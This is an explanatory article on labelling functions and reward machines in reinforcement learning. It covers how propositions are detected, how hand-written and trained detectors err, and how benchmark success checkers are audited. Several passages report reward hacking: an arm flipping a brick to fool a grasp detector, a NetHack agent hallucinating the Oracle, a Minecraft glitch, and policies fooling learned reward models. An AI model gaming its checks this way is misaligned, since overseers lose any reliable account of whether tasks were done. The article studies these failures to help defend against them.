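# Labelling functions for formal task specifications: how propositions are detected, how detectors fail, and how agents exploit them

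## What a labelling function does in a formal task specification

A formal task specification describes a task in an exact form, such as a logical formula or an automaton, so that a computer can decide from a record of events whether an agent has completed it. Researchers use these specifications in program verification, robotics and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The specification contains only symbols, and a labelling function connects them to the environment. At every step, the function takes what has just happened as input and returns the set of symbols that are true.

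In a small example, an agent moves about a grid that contains a key, a locked door and some patches of lava. Its task is to get the key, then open the door, and never touch lava. The order of events is clear, but whether the agent has the key at a given moment must be determined separately. A real robot does this with a camera and software that can make errors.

### States, propositions and traces

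A state *s* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. In the example, it records where the agent stands, whether it is carrying the key and whether the door is open. An action *a* is something the agent can do in one step, such as moving to the next cell, picking up the key or opening the door. The current state and the action determine how likely each next state *s′* is. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*. Training changes the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

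An atomic proposition, or proposition for short, is a basic statement that is true or false at a given moment. The example needs three: *key* for "the agent holds the key", *door* for "the door is open" and *lava* for "the agent is touching lava". Together they make up the set AP. The labelling function is then a map

L: S × A × S → 2^AP

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and 2^AP the set of all subsets of AP, of which there are eight here. When the agent opens the door with the key in its hand, L returns {key, door}. Lava is missing from that set, so it counts as false. The component that decides a single proposition is a detector, and the L of the example has three.

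L takes the whole step (s, a, s′) as input, not just the final state s′, because some propositions concern what the agent does. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the example of a mining robot. The proposition for gold becomes true when the robot digs in one of certain cells, not when it just stands in one.

Over an episode, L produces a sequence of label sets called the trace, which is the specification's only input. Two episodes with the same trace are therefore evaluated identically, even if they differ in ways that no proposition covers. If the designer had left *lava* out of AP, no formula over *key* and *door* could have expressed the ban on touching lava.

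### From a formula to a reward machine

The usual way to write down the order of events is temporal logic, which Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed as a tool for proving that computer programs behave correctly. Two of its operators are enough for the example. F(p), "eventually p", is true if p holds now or at some later moment. G(p), "always p", is true if p holds now and at every later moment. The task becomes

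F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G(¬lava)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The inner F door applies from the moment at which *key* is true, and this is what puts the key before the door. The notation also settles cases that the English sentence leaves vague. Pnueli counts the present as part of the future, so a single step at which *key* and *door* are both true satisfies the first half of the formula. A designer who wants the door to open strictly later has to write something else.

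Pnueli did not need detectors because the states he reasoned about were those of a program, made up of its variables and its current position in the code. He pointed out that for a system with finitely many states, one can work out the value of every proposition in every state and list the results in a table. Nobody can make such a table for what a robot's camera will see.

A formula gives a verdict on a whole sequence, but a reinforcement learner needs a reward at each step. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machine, an automaton that provides these rewards. In its simple form, a reward machine has a finite set U of states, a starting state, and two functions. When the machine is in state u and the label set is σ, δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state and δᵣ(u, σ)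 gives the reward for that step. The machine's current state is the task state, since it records what the agent has achieved so far. Designers can draw a reward machine by hand, and software can translate specifications in several formal languages into one.

The machine for the example has four states: *start*, *has key*, *done* and *failed*. From *start*, any label set containing *lava* leads to *failed*. A label set with *key* but neither *door* nor *lava* leads to *has key*. One with both *key* and *door* but no *lava* leads straight to *done*, as the formula requires. Any other label set leaves the machine in *start*. From *has key*, *lava* again leads to *failed*, while *door* without *lava* leads to *done*. The machine can't leave *done* or *failed*. Entering *done* earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. The task therefore ends once the door is open, and lava has no effect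 after that. Ending the episode there is a choice, because G taken literally applies forever.

The first machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew in 2018 has the same shape. Its task is to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. In this version, reaching the office with the coffee earns the reward regardless of what else is true at that step. The later version, in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), adds the condition that no decoration breaks at the same step. The two events never coincide in their grid, so the change has no effect there. But detectors that can err might well label both events at the same step, and the two machines would then give different rewards.

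Here is an episode of five steps, with the task state after each.

| Step | What the agent does | Label set | Task state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks towards the key | { } | start | 0 |
| 2 | picks up the key | {key} | has key | 0 |
| 3 | walks around the lava | {key} | has key | 0 |
| 4 | reaches the door | {key} | has key | 0 |
| 5 | opens the door | {key, door} | done | 1 |

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a goal trace. If the agent had crossed the lava at step 3, the label set would have been {key, lava}, the machine would have moved to *failed*, and the trace would have been a dead-end trace. If the episode had stopped after step 4, the trace would have been incomplete.

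### Why the agent has to know the task state

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The example breaks this assumption. Suppose a second agent crosses the lava at step 3, unharmed, and arrives at the same door as the agent in the table. Before step 5, both agents are in the same cell with the key in hand and the door shut, so their states are identical. They then take the same action and reach the same next state. The agent in the table should receive a reward of 1 and the second agent 0, but any function of (s, a, s′) must give them the same reward.

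Adding the task state solves the problem. The first agent is now in the pair (s, *has key*) and the second in (s, *failed*), and these are different situations. On each step the environment moves as before and the machine follows:

u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)),  r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ if u′ is the machine state that this rule yields, and zero otherwise. The pairs therefore form an ordinary decision problem over S × U, four times as large as the original, and the agent can learn a policy π(a | s, u) with standard methods. A reward machine can distinguish histories only as far as a finite set of regular expressions can, so it cannot, for instance, keep an unlimited count of visits to a cell.

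The learner can also use the machine's structure to learn about all of its states at once. Given one observed step and its label set, it can compute what the machine would have done from each state. In one test in the 2020 paper, a simulated running creature had to go back and forth between two points. With this method, it completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. A learner that had the same task state but not the extra computed experience was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

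All of this depends on L. Write L* for the true labelling function, which gives every proposition the meaning the designer intended, and L̂ (L-hat) for the one actually in use. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that the pair (s, u) is enough for optimal decisions if the agent can consult L*, because only then can it compute u correctly. An agent with L̂ computes some û instead. After a single wrong label, û may differ from u, and the policy then acts as though the task were at a different stage. Strictly speaking, the agent is now in a partially observable decision process, where part of the relevant state is hidden from it.

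The labelling function determines the rewards during training. It also supplies the labels needed to track u, which the policy still takes as an input after deployment, when there may be no rewards. These two uses can rely on labels of different accuracy. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues assume that rewards are correct during training but that the agent's labels are imperfect throughout. This is realistic where engineers can instrument a laboratory but not the place where the robot will work. In the 2025 paper, the training rewards also come from L̂, so the agent is trained on a surrogate for the specified task.

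### Three ways a label can be wrong

The logic and the automaton only manipulate symbols. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols, and compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Task specifications raise this problem in practice. Li and colleagues (2025) imagine a boss who tells an employee to get the "dax" and then throw away the "blick". The employee knows the order of the two tasks but can't do either without knowing what the words refer to.

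A label may be wrong because the detector measures badly. The mining robot in the 2024 paper always knows which cell it is in, so the state is fully observed, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It gives one pyrite cell a 60 per cent chance of holding gold. If it labels a cell as gold whenever gold seems more likely than not, it will be wrong every time it digs there.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false detections when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is correct 99 per cent of the time, both when coffee is present and when it is absent. Using the share of coffee cells as the prior probability, they calculate that coffee is present only about 65 per cent of the time when the sensor detects it. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same calculation gives about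 48 per cent, so a detection is slightly more likely to be false than true.

The fact may also not be visible from where the agent is. Li and colleagues built a small driving task in which the agent has only a forward-facing camera and is penalised, after a delay, for running a red light. If it backs through the junction, the light never comes into view. They also built a kitchen-cleaning task in which the agent starts in the entrance hall and cannot know whether the dishes are clean until it goes and looks. A more accurate image classifier would not help in either case, because the information is not in the image. The agent has to turn round, go into the kitchen, or act on a guess.

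Finally, the definition may not match what the designer meant. Suppose the designer codes *lava* as "the centre of the robot is over a lava cell". Even if the code uses exact coordinates and always evaluates this condition correctly, a wide robot can drive along the edge with two wheels in the lava without making *lava* true. Similarly, *door* might become true once the door has moved five degrees, when the designer wanted it open wide enough for a trolley. Averaging repeated measurements doesn't help, because every measurement gives the same wrong answer. Someone has to notice the mismatch and rewrite the definition. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines do not in general solve this problem, because a designer may forget to penalise some bad outcome and an agent may find unintended ways to collect reward. A reward machine makes it easier to specify the order of a task's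 steps correctly, but the designer must still define propositions such as *door* correctly.

These errors rarely show up in published experiments, because the labels usually come from the simulator. The program that places the lava on the grid also stores its coordinates, so the detector for *lava* is a lookup, much like Pnueli's table. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that nearly all work combining formal languages with deep reinforcement learning relies on hand-made detectors like this, and Parac and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection. Such a detector rules out bad measurement and hidden facts. The definition of *lava* can still be bad, but the experimenter normally computes the agent's score from the same code, so the robot with two wheels in the lava loses no points.

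Even in a simulator, someone has to define the labels. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that a user must write a suitable labelling function for each environment and task, general enough to serve many tasks yet specific enough for the current one. They replace the labelling function with conditions on the environment's state, such as inequalities on the agent's coordinates, which they attach directly to the machine's transitions. In their experiments, this performs as well as ordinary reward machines. The approach seems to suit environments whose state is a short list of meaningful numbers. If the state is a camera image, "the agent holds the key" would have to become an inequality over pixels, which would probably be hard to write without training a detector first.

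## Detectors written as code, by engineers and by language models

The simplest detector is a few lines of code that test numbers. In a simulator, the numbers are state variables such as the coordinates of the key. On a real robot, they come from sensors, such as one that measures the gap between the gripper's fingers. An engineer chooses the quantities, sets a threshold for each and joins the tests with "and" or "or".

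### A detector for "the agent holds the key"

Suppose a robot arm has to pick the key up from a table. An engineer might write

key = 1 if w < 0.5 cm and d < 2 cm, otherwise 0

where w is the gap between the fingers and d is the distance from the point midway between the fingertips to the centre of the key. In words, the gripper is closed and the key is within 2 cm of it.

This detector will be right for most grasps, but it also returns 1 when the key lies on the table beside a closed gripper, and when the closed fingers press down on the key or push it along. These are false positives, where the detector reports an event that did not happen. It also has false negatives, where the robot has the key and the detector returns 0. If the key is 7 cm long and the robot holds it near the tip, the key's centre is about 3 cm from the gripper, which is too far to count. If the key has a thick plastic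 head, the fingers may stop 0.8 cm apart, so the gripper never counts as closed.

Changing the threshold on d reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The robot can grasp the key anywhere along its length, so d lies between 0 and 3.5 cm in real grasps. Suppose a loose key beside the gripper can be as close as 1 cm. With a threshold of 1 cm, the detector rejects loose keys but also misses every grasp more than 1 cm from the middle of the key. Raising the threshold to just above 3.5 cm stops distance from ruling out real grasps, but the detector then counts every loose key within that range as held. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the distances for held and loose keys overlap.

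Adding a test may help more than changing the threshold. A condition added with "and" can only change the detector's output from one to zero, so it can remove false positives but not false negatives, and it may add false negatives. The key's height is an obvious candidate, because something must be holding the key up if it is well above the table.

### The brick that the robot turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for the finished stack learned nothing, so they added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking. They counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

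While they were designing these rewards, the agent found that it could also collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the code measured the height at the wrong point on the brick. In *Specification gaming* (2020), a widely read post on such cases, Krakovna identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The post says the agent was rewarded for the height of that face, but Krakovna corrects this in a comment, explaining that the agent received a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. The fault was therefore in a yes-or-no detector, and flipping the brick was the easiest way to make it return "yes".

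Popov and colleagues also found that, in one version, the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would have ended the grasping rewards before the stacking reward arrived. A reward machine that gives the grasping reward only once, on entering the "grasped" state, would remove that incentive. It would not fix the flipped-brick problem, because the machine receives only the label. The final policies, trained after these repairs, stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

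A hand-written test can also fail because it checks how something looks rather than what it is. One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the environment's code records a success when a nearby character looks like the Oracle. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that passed this test in about 30 per cent of episodes but almost never left the first level. The agent had learned to kill and eat a monster that causes hallucinations, then stay near another creature until that creature looked to it like the Oracle. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Minecraft, where a glitch in the recipe book makes an item appear in the inventory without the player crafting it. The reward code checked the inventory, and the agent learned to use the glitch.

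### How often hand-written tests are wrong

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a defect rate than these anecdotes do. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, they examined the success checkers of 142 simulated robot tasks from three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Each checker is a hand-written detector for a single proposition, "the robot has done the task". They found 61 defects across 49 tasks, about a third of those examined. This is probably an undercount, because their method tried at most four suspected faults per task.

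| Cause | Example | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | a bottle counts as shaken once the robot lifts it | 17 | 0 |
| Requirement not in the instruction | a figure 8 fails because it is half a turn round | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect signal | an "open" command counts as letting go | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | a straw across the rim counts as in the cup | 10 | 0 |
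| Verdict too early | a stack of blocks counts while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

Most of this follows from requiring every condition to hold. A checker that omits a condition can accept unfinished work, and one that adds a condition can reject good work. The indirect signals are more interesting because, like the first half of the key detector, they concern whether the gripper is closed. RoboTwin's code infers this from the last command sent to the gripper, not from the fingers themselves. The command must be above 0.8 for a release and below 0.2 for a grasp. In one task, the robot had to put a computer mouse on a stand. The checker returned success one simulation step after the command to open, while the mouse was still between the fingers, 21 cm above the stand. In another, a cup stood on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the checker returned failure because the command was 0.7.

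Some of these false positives only reported success too early. In ten RoboTwin cases, the checker returned success while the robot still held the object, and when Song and colleagues let the simulation continue, the object ended up in the right place every time. But a robot that stopped while still holding the object would also have been credited with success. A reward machine has the same weakness, since a label that is true for one step is enough to move it to the next state.

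The errors also affected robots whose developers had not set out to exploit them. Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same episodes, which changed between 3.1 and 5.6 per cent of the verdicts for five published policies on RoboTwin. The ranking of the policies stayed the same, so the errors matter less to anyone who uses the benchmark only to compare them. The effect on a single proposition can be far greater. On a bell-ringing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent, because the simulator can report a contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm.

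These errors went unnoticed because RoboTwin's developers had tested each checker on a scripted expert, which does the task the way the checker's developer had in mind. The expert never stops halfway or completes the task by an unusual route. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited several benchmarks by hand and found the same pattern. In one task, the instruction is to place a shoe on a mat, but the checker also requires the toe to point a certain way. The demonstrations point the toe that way too, so they can't reveal the extra requirement.

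### Labelling code from a language model

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, in most cases GPT-4o, to write labelling functions. The model first receives an English description of the task and a picture of the environment, and writes a reward machine. In a further prompt, it receives that machine and a list of the variables that code may read, and writes one Python function per event, each returning true or false. The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", and the policy takes a numerical encoding of that instruction as an input.

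One of the tasks, DoorKey from the MiniGrid family of small grid worlds, is almost the running example without the lava. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. The code may read the contents of each cell, the agent's position and direction, the size of the grid and the object that the agent is carrying. The generated detector for the key is one line that checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key". It has no threshold, because MiniGrid stores the type of the carried object. The detector for the door searches the grid and returns true if it finds any open door. The machine gives a reward of 0.2 for the key and subtracts it if the agent drops the key, then gives 0.3 for the door and 1 for the goal.

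A second model prompt acts as a critic, checking that every event has a function, that the code uses only the permitted variables and that the logic is right. The first model then revises its answer, and this repeats over several rounds. A person can take the critic's place, as happened in three of the seven groups of tasks. In one, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, it offered too few intermediate rewards. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp the object but not move it to its target, until a person rescaled them.

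These corrections all concern the automaton or its rewards, although the one about dropping the key also needed a new event. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no labelling function that a person had to repair, and no false-positive or false-negative rates, but their printed code suggests that errors could go unnoticed. In a task with two locked doors, the function for "entered the goal room" returns true when the agent is in one of the five leftmost columns of the grid. The model's comment describes this as an "example check". The number of columns presumably suits the layout in the picture. On a map with the goal room on the right, the function would give wrong labels without raising an error. The machine uses the function only after the agent has opened the last door, which limits the harm.

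The paper's larger check used 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, which generates grid-world tasks from a fixed list of rules and goals. Several open-weight models wrote the automata and the labelling code, and another language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better, and one, Mistral-Small, was better at writing automata than labelling code. The ordering of the models seems more trustworthy than their scores. The judge came from the same Qwen family as one of the strongest models, and its verdict was an opinion about the code rather than a test result. XLand-MiniGrid has built-in tests for goals such as "the agent holds this object", so for some propositions it should be possible to run the generated function alongside the built-in test and count the disagreements.

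The generated code worked well as a training signal. On three hard MiniGrid tasks, agents with the machine earned close to the maximum reward, while an ordinary learner, a learner with an exploration bonus and a language model acting directly made no progress. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, the agent learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while a learner with only the final reward made very little progress. On Meta-World, the machine helped on most tasks, but the gains were less even. All these results are averages over three training runs. None of the competing agents had intermediate rewards from a machine, so the results show that the generated detectors are good enough to learn from, but not how they compare with detectors written by an engineer.

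*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tested separately how well a language model writes the automaton. The model produced an automaton equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and in all 120 when given the propositions. Writing the automaton is no longer the hard part, at least for short tasks like these. *RM-VLM* kept this step but replaced labelling code with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to decide which propositions are true.

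### What the code needs to read

Code has advantages as a detector. It runs in a tiny fraction of a second, gives the same answer each time, and anyone who can program can read it. A programmer can see the mistake in the five-column test by reading the source, whereas the same mistake inside a neural network would have to show up in its behaviour first.

Readable code can also be audited automatically, which is how Song and colleagues found their 61 defects. A language model described what the instruction requires and, separately, what the checker tests. From the differences, it predicted states in which the checker would be wrong, then wrote programs to produce those states in the simulator. For 183 of the 568 predictions, the checker gave the verdict that the model expected. A vision-language model that had not seen the code then looked at pictures of each scene and rejected about two thirds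 of these cases, many because the state was physically unrealistic. Two people checked the remaining defects and agreed with every one. The audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task, so it could be run on every detector before training starts. Generated detectors would need auditing too, since a language model may also leave out a condition.

The main limit of such detectors is that the variables they read must exist. They often do for an agent that works on software. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) counts unit tests, the small programs that check other programs, as labelling functions, and a test can read the files that the agent has changed. A robot has such variables less often. Popov and colleagues noted that finding the bricks' positions outside the simulator would take extra equipment, and the key detector likewise needs the key's position.

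Improving a detector's code can make it harder to use on a real robot. To repair the gripper tests, Song and colleagues replaced the commanded value with the force between the fingers and the object, and required success to last for one second. The command is available on any robot, since the robot's own software sends it. The simulator computes the force anyway, but a real gripper can measure it only with suitable sensors. An engineer with only a camera will usually train a detector on labelled examples instead.

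## Detectors trained on labelled examples and reused across tasks

A detector can also be a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes. To build one for "the agent holds the key", an engineer collects states or camera images, marks each one true or false, and trains a neural network until its outputs match the marks. The engineer doesn't have to work out which measurements define holding, but someone has to label the examples, which would be a lot of work if every new task needed its own set. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues label propositions instead of tasks, so the same labels can be used for every reward machine that uses those propositions.

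### One classifier, many reward machines

The method starts with an environment M that gives no rewards, a set AP of propositions and a fixed dataset D. The dataset contains recorded episodes in which every state is labelled with the propositions that are true there according to L*. The agent cannot consult L* about any other state. The labelling function here takes only the state as input, which is enough if no proposition concerns the action itself.

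1. Train L̂ on D, using any method for yes-or-no classification.
2. Choose a reward machine R over the same propositions and start with an untrained policy π(a | s, u).
3. Begin an episode with the machine in its starting state.
4. Let the agent choose an action from π(a | s, u) and carry it out, which leads to a new state s′.
5. Compute L̂(s′) and pass it to the machine, which gives the next task state u′ and the reward r.
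6. Update the policy from this step with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Return to step 4, or to step 3 if the machine has reached a final state.

Only step 1 uses labels. For a new task, the designer writes a new machine and repeats the other steps with the same L̂.

The agent is solving the surrogate task (M, R, L̂), while the designer wants it to solve the true task (M, R, L*). The two tasks share an environment and a machine, so they give identical rewards for any episode in which L̂ and L* agree at every step. Suppose L̂ labels the key as held when the gripper has only closed beside it. The machine then moves to *has key* in the surrogate task but stays in *start* in the true task. The agent gets no signal of this difference, because all its rewards depend on L̂.

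### Rewards for getting closer

The agent learns nothing useful from step 6 until it receives some reward. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never lift a box, so the machine stays in its first state and every reward is zero. Li and colleagues therefore add a shaping reward, a small bonus for getting closer to the machine's next transition.

To measure closeness, they train two more functions for each proposition on the same dataset, one for making the proposition true and one for making it false. These are the 2|AP| primitive value functions. Each gives the expected value of γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and k is the delay, in steps, before the best policy reaches the goal. The value is 1 if the goal is immediately achievable and falls towards 0 as the delay grows. For compound conditions, the method combines these values:

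V(φ or ψ) ≈ max(V(φ), V(ψ)),  V(φ and ψ) ≈ min(V(φ), V(ψ))

Five propositions can form about 4.3 billion logically distinct conditions, and ten primitive value functions give an estimate for each.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches either a red triangle or any green object. The nearest red object is 3 steps away, so its value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The nearest triangle is 5 steps away, with a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and the nearest green object is 8 steps away, with a value of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. "Red and triangle" gets the smaller of the red and triangle values, 0.59. The whole condition gets the larger of 0.59 and the green value, which is also 0.59. If the agent takes a step towards the triangle, the estimate rises to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the agent receives the difference of 0.07 as its shaping reward.

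This estimate may be too high. The nearest red object could be a circle and the nearest triangle could be blue, with the only red triangle 10 steps away. The agent would then do best to head for the green object, and the true value would be 0.43. The minimum used for "and" is never too low, because meeting two conditions at once is at least as hard as meeting either. The maximum used for "or" is never too high, but it may be too low. If a light switches on and off at random, the agent may have to wait for "on" or for "off", but "on or off" is true immediately.

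When the machine has several transitions left to make, the method multiplies the value of the next transition's condition by a rough estimate of what the agent can earn from then on:

V(s, u) ≈ max over transitions of V(φ) × (r + γ v(u′))

Here φ is the condition on the transition, r is its reward and v(u′) is the estimate for the task state it leads to, which depends only on the machine's graph. The standard shaping reward, proportional to γV(s′, u′) − V(s, u), does not change which policy is best. Li and colleagues left out the γ, which weakens the theoretical guarantees but worked much better in their experiments. The example may explain why, since the standard formula would give 0 for the step towards the triangle and −0.06 for standing still, while theirs gives 0.07 and 0.

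An error in a primitive value function mostly affects how quickly the agent learns. An error in L̂ changes the task that it learns.

### What 350 episodes were enough for

Li and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six coloured shapes in random positions. Its five propositions are that the object in the agent's cell is red, green, blue, a triangle or a circle. Its dataset contains 5,000 episodes of 100 random moves each. DrawerWorld, adapted from Meta-World, has a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. Its propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes the robot has lifted and which box is in which drawer. The researchers collected its dataset by steering the arm by hand through 350 episodes, handling at most one box in each.

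The table gives returns under L*, averaged over five training runs. "Reward model" is a baseline that learns each task's reward directly.

| Task | Goal | Best episode in the data | Full method | No shaping | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | red, then green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Loop | the same, over and over | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Logic | all six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
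| Safety | each colour in order, no triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold-Red-Box | keep the red box lifted | 736 | 1538 | 0 | 0 |
| Pickup-Each-Box | lift red, then blue, then green box | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box | uncover the green box, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

In Hold-Red-Box (Lift-Red-Box in the paper's first version), the agent earns 1 for every step on which it holds the box up, and it scored about twice as much as the best recorded episode. The Pickup-Each-Box result is more surprising because no recorded episode contains a success. The detectors were trained on examples of each box being lifted, and the reward machine supplied the order. Li and colleagues write in their analysis that the data must cover the states of the environment but not the possible sequences of states.

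The agent failed in about two out of five episodes on Show-Green-Box. This task depends on five propositions, since the green box may be in either drawer or in neither, whereas Hold-Red-Box depends on one. The failures may come from wrong labels or from the difficulty of learning a longer behaviour.

In DrawerWorld, the method succeeded with shaping and scored zero without it. A simpler version, which used the task state but ignored the environment state, did almost as well as the full method in GeoGrid but earned nothing in DrawerWorld. Two other baselines imitated the recorded actions and did about as well as the average recorded episode or worse.

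The reward model was trained on the same labelled episodes, with the tasks known in advance, but without propositions or a reward machine. In DrawerWorld, agents trained on its rewards earned high returns under the reward model but close to zero under L*. Anyone watching only the training reward would have concluded that the agents had learned the tasks. Successful episodes were rare in the data, so the model probably had little basis for distinguishing success from behaviour that was merely unfamiliar. L̂ had an easier problem because its training set contained many examples of both lifted and unlifted boxes.

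Conditions in DrawerWorld were favourable for a classifier. The detectors took the positions of the objects and the gripper as input, not camera images. A hand-written function supplied all the labels, and the final scores used the same definitions.

### What labels cost

GeoGrid's dataset has about 500,000 states with five labels each. The function produced these labels automatically, but a person who took one second per label would need almost 90 eight-hour days.

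Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, made a similar estimate for 132,853 videos of people handling everyday objects. Labelling all 151 propositions in their vocabulary by hand, at ten minutes per video, would take 2,760 working days. They instead inferred labels from the action name that already came with each video. If someone picks up a cup, for example, the cup is not in the hand before the action and is in the hand afterwards. Writing such conditions once for each of about 170 actions would take an expert four days. This method labels only about a quarter of the propositions in each video, which would take 690 days by hand.

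The resulting detectors were much better for some propositions than for others. Migimatsu and Bohg measured them by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if both false positives and false negatives are few. The F1 was 0.92 over all test labels, but the average across the 35 kinds of proposition was 0.65. "In" scored 0.89 and "far" scored 0.16. A reward machine that depended on "far" would therefore have a poor detector despite the good overall score. The method also can't label a proposition that no action changes.

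A detector for one proposition on one robot needs much less labelled data. For *PAKT* (2026), a person steered the robot and held down a button whenever the task was in a successful state, which produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. *GroundedDream* (2026) used 80 recorded attempts for each of four real-robot tasks: 50 to train a success classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Fifteen tests are too few to establish high accuracy, because a classifier that passed all of them could still have an error rate of up to about 18 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

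*GroundedDream* reports a larger test on a simulated set of tasks, in which the classifier judged 468 of 500 attempts (93.6 per cent) correctly. It missed 8 of 276 successes (3 per cent) and accepted 24 of 224 failures (11 per cent). False positives matter more when the classifier supplies the reward, because they reward the agent for failing.

The robot can also help decide which labels are worth requesting. In *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (2023), it chooses its actions and its questions to an expert to reduce its uncertainty about its classifiers. Other methods use no proposition labels and infer what the propositions mean from task rewards.

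A proposition can remain ambiguous however many labels are collected. Li and colleagues caution that such ambiguity "remains a concern", though their experiments avoid it because code produced the labels. If several people label images for "the drawer is open", some may accept a gap of one centimetre and others may not. The classifier will learn some compromise between their standards, which nobody wrote down or can read off the network.

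### States that the labelled data did not cover

A classifier's test accuracy is an average over the states in its test set. Suppose a detector for *key* is wrong whenever the gripper presses the key against the table, and right otherwise. If such states make up 1 per cent of the test set, the detector is 99 per cent accurate there, but its accuracy falls to 80 per cent under a trained policy that spends 20 per cent of its time in them. Training can draw a policy towards such states when the detector's output is the reward, but the accuracy can change even without that incentive.

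Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* with a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. A fixed detector, a pretrained vision-language model, judged each attempt from one picture taken by a low camera in front of the tray. Any fixed detector could have the same problem. The policy learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the detector did not influence training.

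One kind of failure is a hover, where the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor. The detector accepted 0 of 160 hovers as successes when the cube was above the tray's 2 cm rim, but 148 of 160 when it was below the rim, which can hide the gap under the cube. Training the policy raised its success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent, but a larger share of the remaining hovers were below the rim. The detector therefore accepted 50.0 per cent of the trained policy's hovers, compared with 31.1 per cent of an untrained policy's. Undetected hovers still fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts because hovers had become so rare.

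This problem did not show up in the original test set, where all hovers for this task and camera were above the rim and the detector accepted no failures. Guan and colleagues established the main effect for only one detector, task and camera. Their policy was a simple scripted controller that used the same height settings whether it released the cube or held on to it, so learning to place cubes lower probably lowered the hovers as well. A neural network policy might behave differently.

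Engineers can guard against failures they foresee by collecting difficult examples before training starts. Li and colleagues deliberately recorded failed grips and dropped boxes, and started each DrawerWorld episode from a random arrangement. The dataset for *PAKT* includes near misses, such as parts the robot had inserted only partway.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can reach states unlike the training data and fool the classifier there, unless the negative examples cover the entire state space. To prevent this, its method asks a person for a modest number of extra labels during training. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, includes a method that adds labels without a person. Every state the policy visits is added to the training set as a negative example, and the classifier is retrained after each round.

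That automatic method works well for detecting final success, which is false for most of an episode, but poorly for *key*. An agent doing the task well holds the key for most of the episode, and the method would label all those states as false. Asking a person works for either kind of proposition. With a reusable L̂, however, the person may have to answer more questions for each new reward machine, because a new task can take the agent to states that no earlier task did.

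## Learning what the symbols mean from task rewards alone

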